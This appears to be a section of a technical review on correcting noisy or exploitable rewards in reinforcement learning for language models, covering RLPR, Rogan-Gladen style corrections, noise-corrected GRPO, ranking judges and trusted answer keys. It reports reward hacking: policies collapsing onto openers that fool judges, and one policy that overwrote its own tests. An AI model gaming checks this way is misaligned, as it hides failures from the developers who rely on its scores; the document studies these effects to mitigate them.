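*RLPR* (Yu, Ji et al., 2025) removes part of the bias by subtracting a second score from the reward. The policy writes its reasoning, the program appends the reference answer, and the reward $r$ is the average probability the policy gives to that answer's tokens, not the output of a yes/no judge. Some answers are easy to guess from the question alone, so *RLPR* also computes the probability without the reasoning, $r'$. The final reward is $r - r'$, clipped to [0, 1].

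After training on 77,000 non-mathematical prompts with the subtraction, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.4 on the science benchmark TheoremQA and 56.5 on the maths benchmark Minerva. Without the subtraction, it scored 52.7 and 54.1.

Subtracting the baseline $r'$ affects group-relative training because the resulting rewards have a lower limit of 0. Without that limit, subtracting the group's mean would remove the baseline, which is the same for every response to a prompt. Suppose the baseline is 0.40 and four responses have scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Their rewards become 0.50, 0.20, 0 and 0, so the policy no longer learns to prefer the third response to the fourth. The subtraction may also change which prompts the training uses, because the team drops prompts whose rewards vary little.

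A developer could adapt the method to a yes/no judge by asking it the same question about an empty response and subtracting the resulting log-odds from those for the real response. This would make scores more comparable between prompts, but it can't remove a preference for particular responses. To target a suspect opener, the developer would need a baseline response that contains the opener without the solution. Yu and colleagues did not test such a baseline.

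#### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

If the judge's errors are random and we know how often they occur, we can replace each verdict $r$ with a corrected one:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - F}{H - F}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula applied to a single response. With $H = 0.80$ and $F = 0.20$, a yes becomes 1.33 and a no becomes −0.33. On average, a good response then gets $0.8 \times 1.33 - 0.2 \times 0.33 = 1$ and a bad one gets 0, as with a perfect judge.

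Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this a backward correction. They also propose a forward correction, which reweights the updates and needs only the miss rate. We can see why by giving a yes a weight equal to the miss rate, here 0.2, and a no a weight of −0.8. A good response then has an average weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and a bad one averages −0.6. As long as J is positive, the update points in the right direction on average, whatever the false-alarm rate.

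To estimate the miss rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected (about 10% of them, according to Gupta and Joshi). When the checker wrongly rejected certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains over the rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

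Both corrections only rescale and shift the verdicts, so the standard form of GRPO cancels them if they are applied before normalization. If the program only subtracts the group's mean, the backward correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The scaling also gives the reward more weight relative to any KL penalty, which can change the final policy.

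El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, address the cancellation by also changing the normalization. They subtract the variance that the judge's errors add to the rewards, which gives an estimate of the standard deviation without those errors. If half of the responses are good, the corrected verdicts in our example have a variance of 0.69, of which 0.44 comes from errors. The remaining 0.25 is the variance of a perfect judge's verdicts. But the estimate is unreliable in small groups. With one yes among eight responses, the estimated variance is about −0.10, and the program has to replace it with a small positive number.

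They tested the method on grade-school maths with two existing reward models, whose scores they converted to verdicts. They measured the error rates on about 1,500 answers, half of them correct answers in which they had changed some numbers. These runs only subtracted the group's mean:

| Policy | Judge's $F$ | Judge's miss rate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
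| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.22 | 0.32 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.02 | 0.39 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.22 | 0.32 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.02 | 0.39 | 52.5% | 59.2% |

On programming problems, where the judge accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

Removing the judge's errors may explain less of this improvement than it seems to. In runs with the standard form of GRPO, Qwen3-0.6B reached 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with only the verdicts corrected, and 79.1% with the new normalization as well. By El Mansouri and colleagues' own argument, correcting only the verdicts changes nothing, so the first two runs should have given the same result. The researchers take the drop to 72.8% as evidence that the method needs both parts, but the 3.7-point difference suggests that chance alone can produce most of the gains in the table.

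In another test, Gupta and Joshi added random errors to a perfect checker. With 10% false alarms and 20% misses, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% with no errors. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but a larger effective learning rate could explain the gain just as well. They also note that these runs left out the usual cap on the size of each update. Restoring the cap in a short test raised an uncorrected run by about 6 points, so part of the damage from the added errors may come from leaving it out.

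The correction also needs many labels. El Mansouri and colleagues' guarantee requires about 2,400 good and 2,400 bad responses to estimate a J of 0.60 to within 10%. The guarantee is conservative, and under ordinary sampling theory about 340 of each are enough. The method uses one pair of rates for all prompts throughout training, so it has the same weakness as a Rogan-Gladen estimate with old rates. Changing numbers in correct answers may also create errors that are easier to spot than the policy's own.

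##### Wrong labels that follow the model's own errors

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on non-random errors. They replaced half of the answer key with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced, after removing those that only looked wrong, which were 16.4% of an earlier dataset of this kind. They gave the correction the true error rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate.

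The forward correction and four other modified training methods all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on a correct key, and none improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark. The result was similar for 600 real database questions, 62% of which had faulty reference answers. Policies trained with the correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than those trained on the repaired questions.

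This is probably because a single pair of error rates averages over two kinds of prompt. The checker works well when the key is right, but when the key contains the policy's most common mistake, the checker accepts that mistake and rejects the right answer, so J is negative for those prompts. A correction based on the overall J amplifies the update for every prompt, including those where the update goes in the wrong direction.

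These errors were in an answer key, but a judge that shares the policy's misconceptions could produce the same pattern. Generating more responses per prompt wouldn't help, because the same error would affect them all. Even for random false alarms and misses, *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that more responses per prompt did not close the accuracy gap in tests with two small Qwen models on grade-school maths. Zhu and Kang found that repairing the labels did work.

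#### Ranking responses instead of asking yes or no

When a judge compares two responses, its general readiness to say yes has no effect, because it doesn't have to decide whether either response is good enough. The reward can be the share of comparisons that a response wins within its group. Comparison can also separate responses that got the same score, as it did in Landesberg's study of choosing among finished responses.

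According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the developers of two leading Chinese models use this approach. Kimi K2's training included pairwise comparisons against a rubric, and Kimi K3's judge writes a rubric and then ranks candidates in a tournament. Neither example is a controlled comparison with a yes/no reward.

Ranking doesn't remove a judge's preference for long or confident responses, and it may add a preference for whichever response is listed first. If all eight responses are bad, one of them still gets the top rank. If all eight are equally good, a judge that can't declare a tie will rank them by irrelevant differences, and training will reinforce those differences.

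Ranking eight responses by comparing every pair in both orders also takes 56 calls to the judge instead of eight. A simple knockout tournament takes seven but doesn't rank all the losers. If the reward is the share of comparisons won, every group has a mean of 0.5, so the reward curve can't show progress and the auditor has to rely entirely on labelled samples.

#### Retraining the judge on its false alarms

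If a policy finds a phrase that fools the judge, a developer can fine-tune the judge to reject it. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of this by Li, in whose study half of the runs on competition maths had collapsed. Li searched for short texts that the judge wrongly accepted and fine-tuned the judge on them. Over ten runs, the average number of false alarms during training fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. The retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets.

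The retrained judges were still vulnerable to new attacks. Li repeated the search against them and found texts that they accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Zhao and colleagues, who discovered the collapse onto "Thought process:", trained a judge to reject responses cut off after the opening. This reduced its false-alarm rate on stock openers to about 0.1%, but they did not use the new judge to train a policy.

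A judge retrained only on bad examples might learn to answer "no" more often, or to reject any response that contains the phrase. The training set should therefore include good responses that open with the same phrase. After retraining, the auditor has to measure the hit rate and calibration again, as for a new judge.

#### Adding a second check

Sending only doubtful cases to another checker often saves compute. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which uses a small language model to recheck an answer only when a rule-based checker has rejected it. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. TinyV can recover misses but can't catch the first checker's false alarms, and it may add some of its own. A more accurate checker doesn't always help much. For example, xVerify classified answers far better than the standard rules but improved the trained policy by only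 0.8 points.

For code, developers can repair the tests. In Zhang's study of weak test suites, an audit of 16 programs per task predicted where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half the false alarms.

Another method penalizes exploitation directly. In one experiment, a policy had learned to overwrite its own tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations that tracked this behaviour and reduced the advantage of responses that scored high on that direction. The share of responses that cheated fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, but the policy still solved only 12.0% of the problems, up from 1.2%. The method also needs access to the policy's activations and an example of the exploit.

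#### Consulting a trusted answer key at intervals

Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when a faulty checker scores most training steps and an error-free one scores the rest. They used the arithmetic tasks from the previous section, in which falsely rewarding one word made accuracy stall and falsely rewarding another made it collapse.

When the false reward had only stalled progress, using the error-free checker once every 10 steps mostly recovered the lost accuracy, though the policy learned more slowly than with a perfect reward. When the false reward had caused collapse, using the checker once every 10 steps only slowed the decline. Preventing collapse required the error-free checker every second step, and therefore trusted labels for half of the training responses.

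In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the faulty checker's false-alarm rate still rose to 1. At that point the faulty checker accepted every response, so the policy learned nothing from the steps that used it, and nearly all further learning came from the error-free steps. A developer who relies on this remedy should check whether the judge still contributes anything, because training on the trusted steps alone might work as well and cost less.
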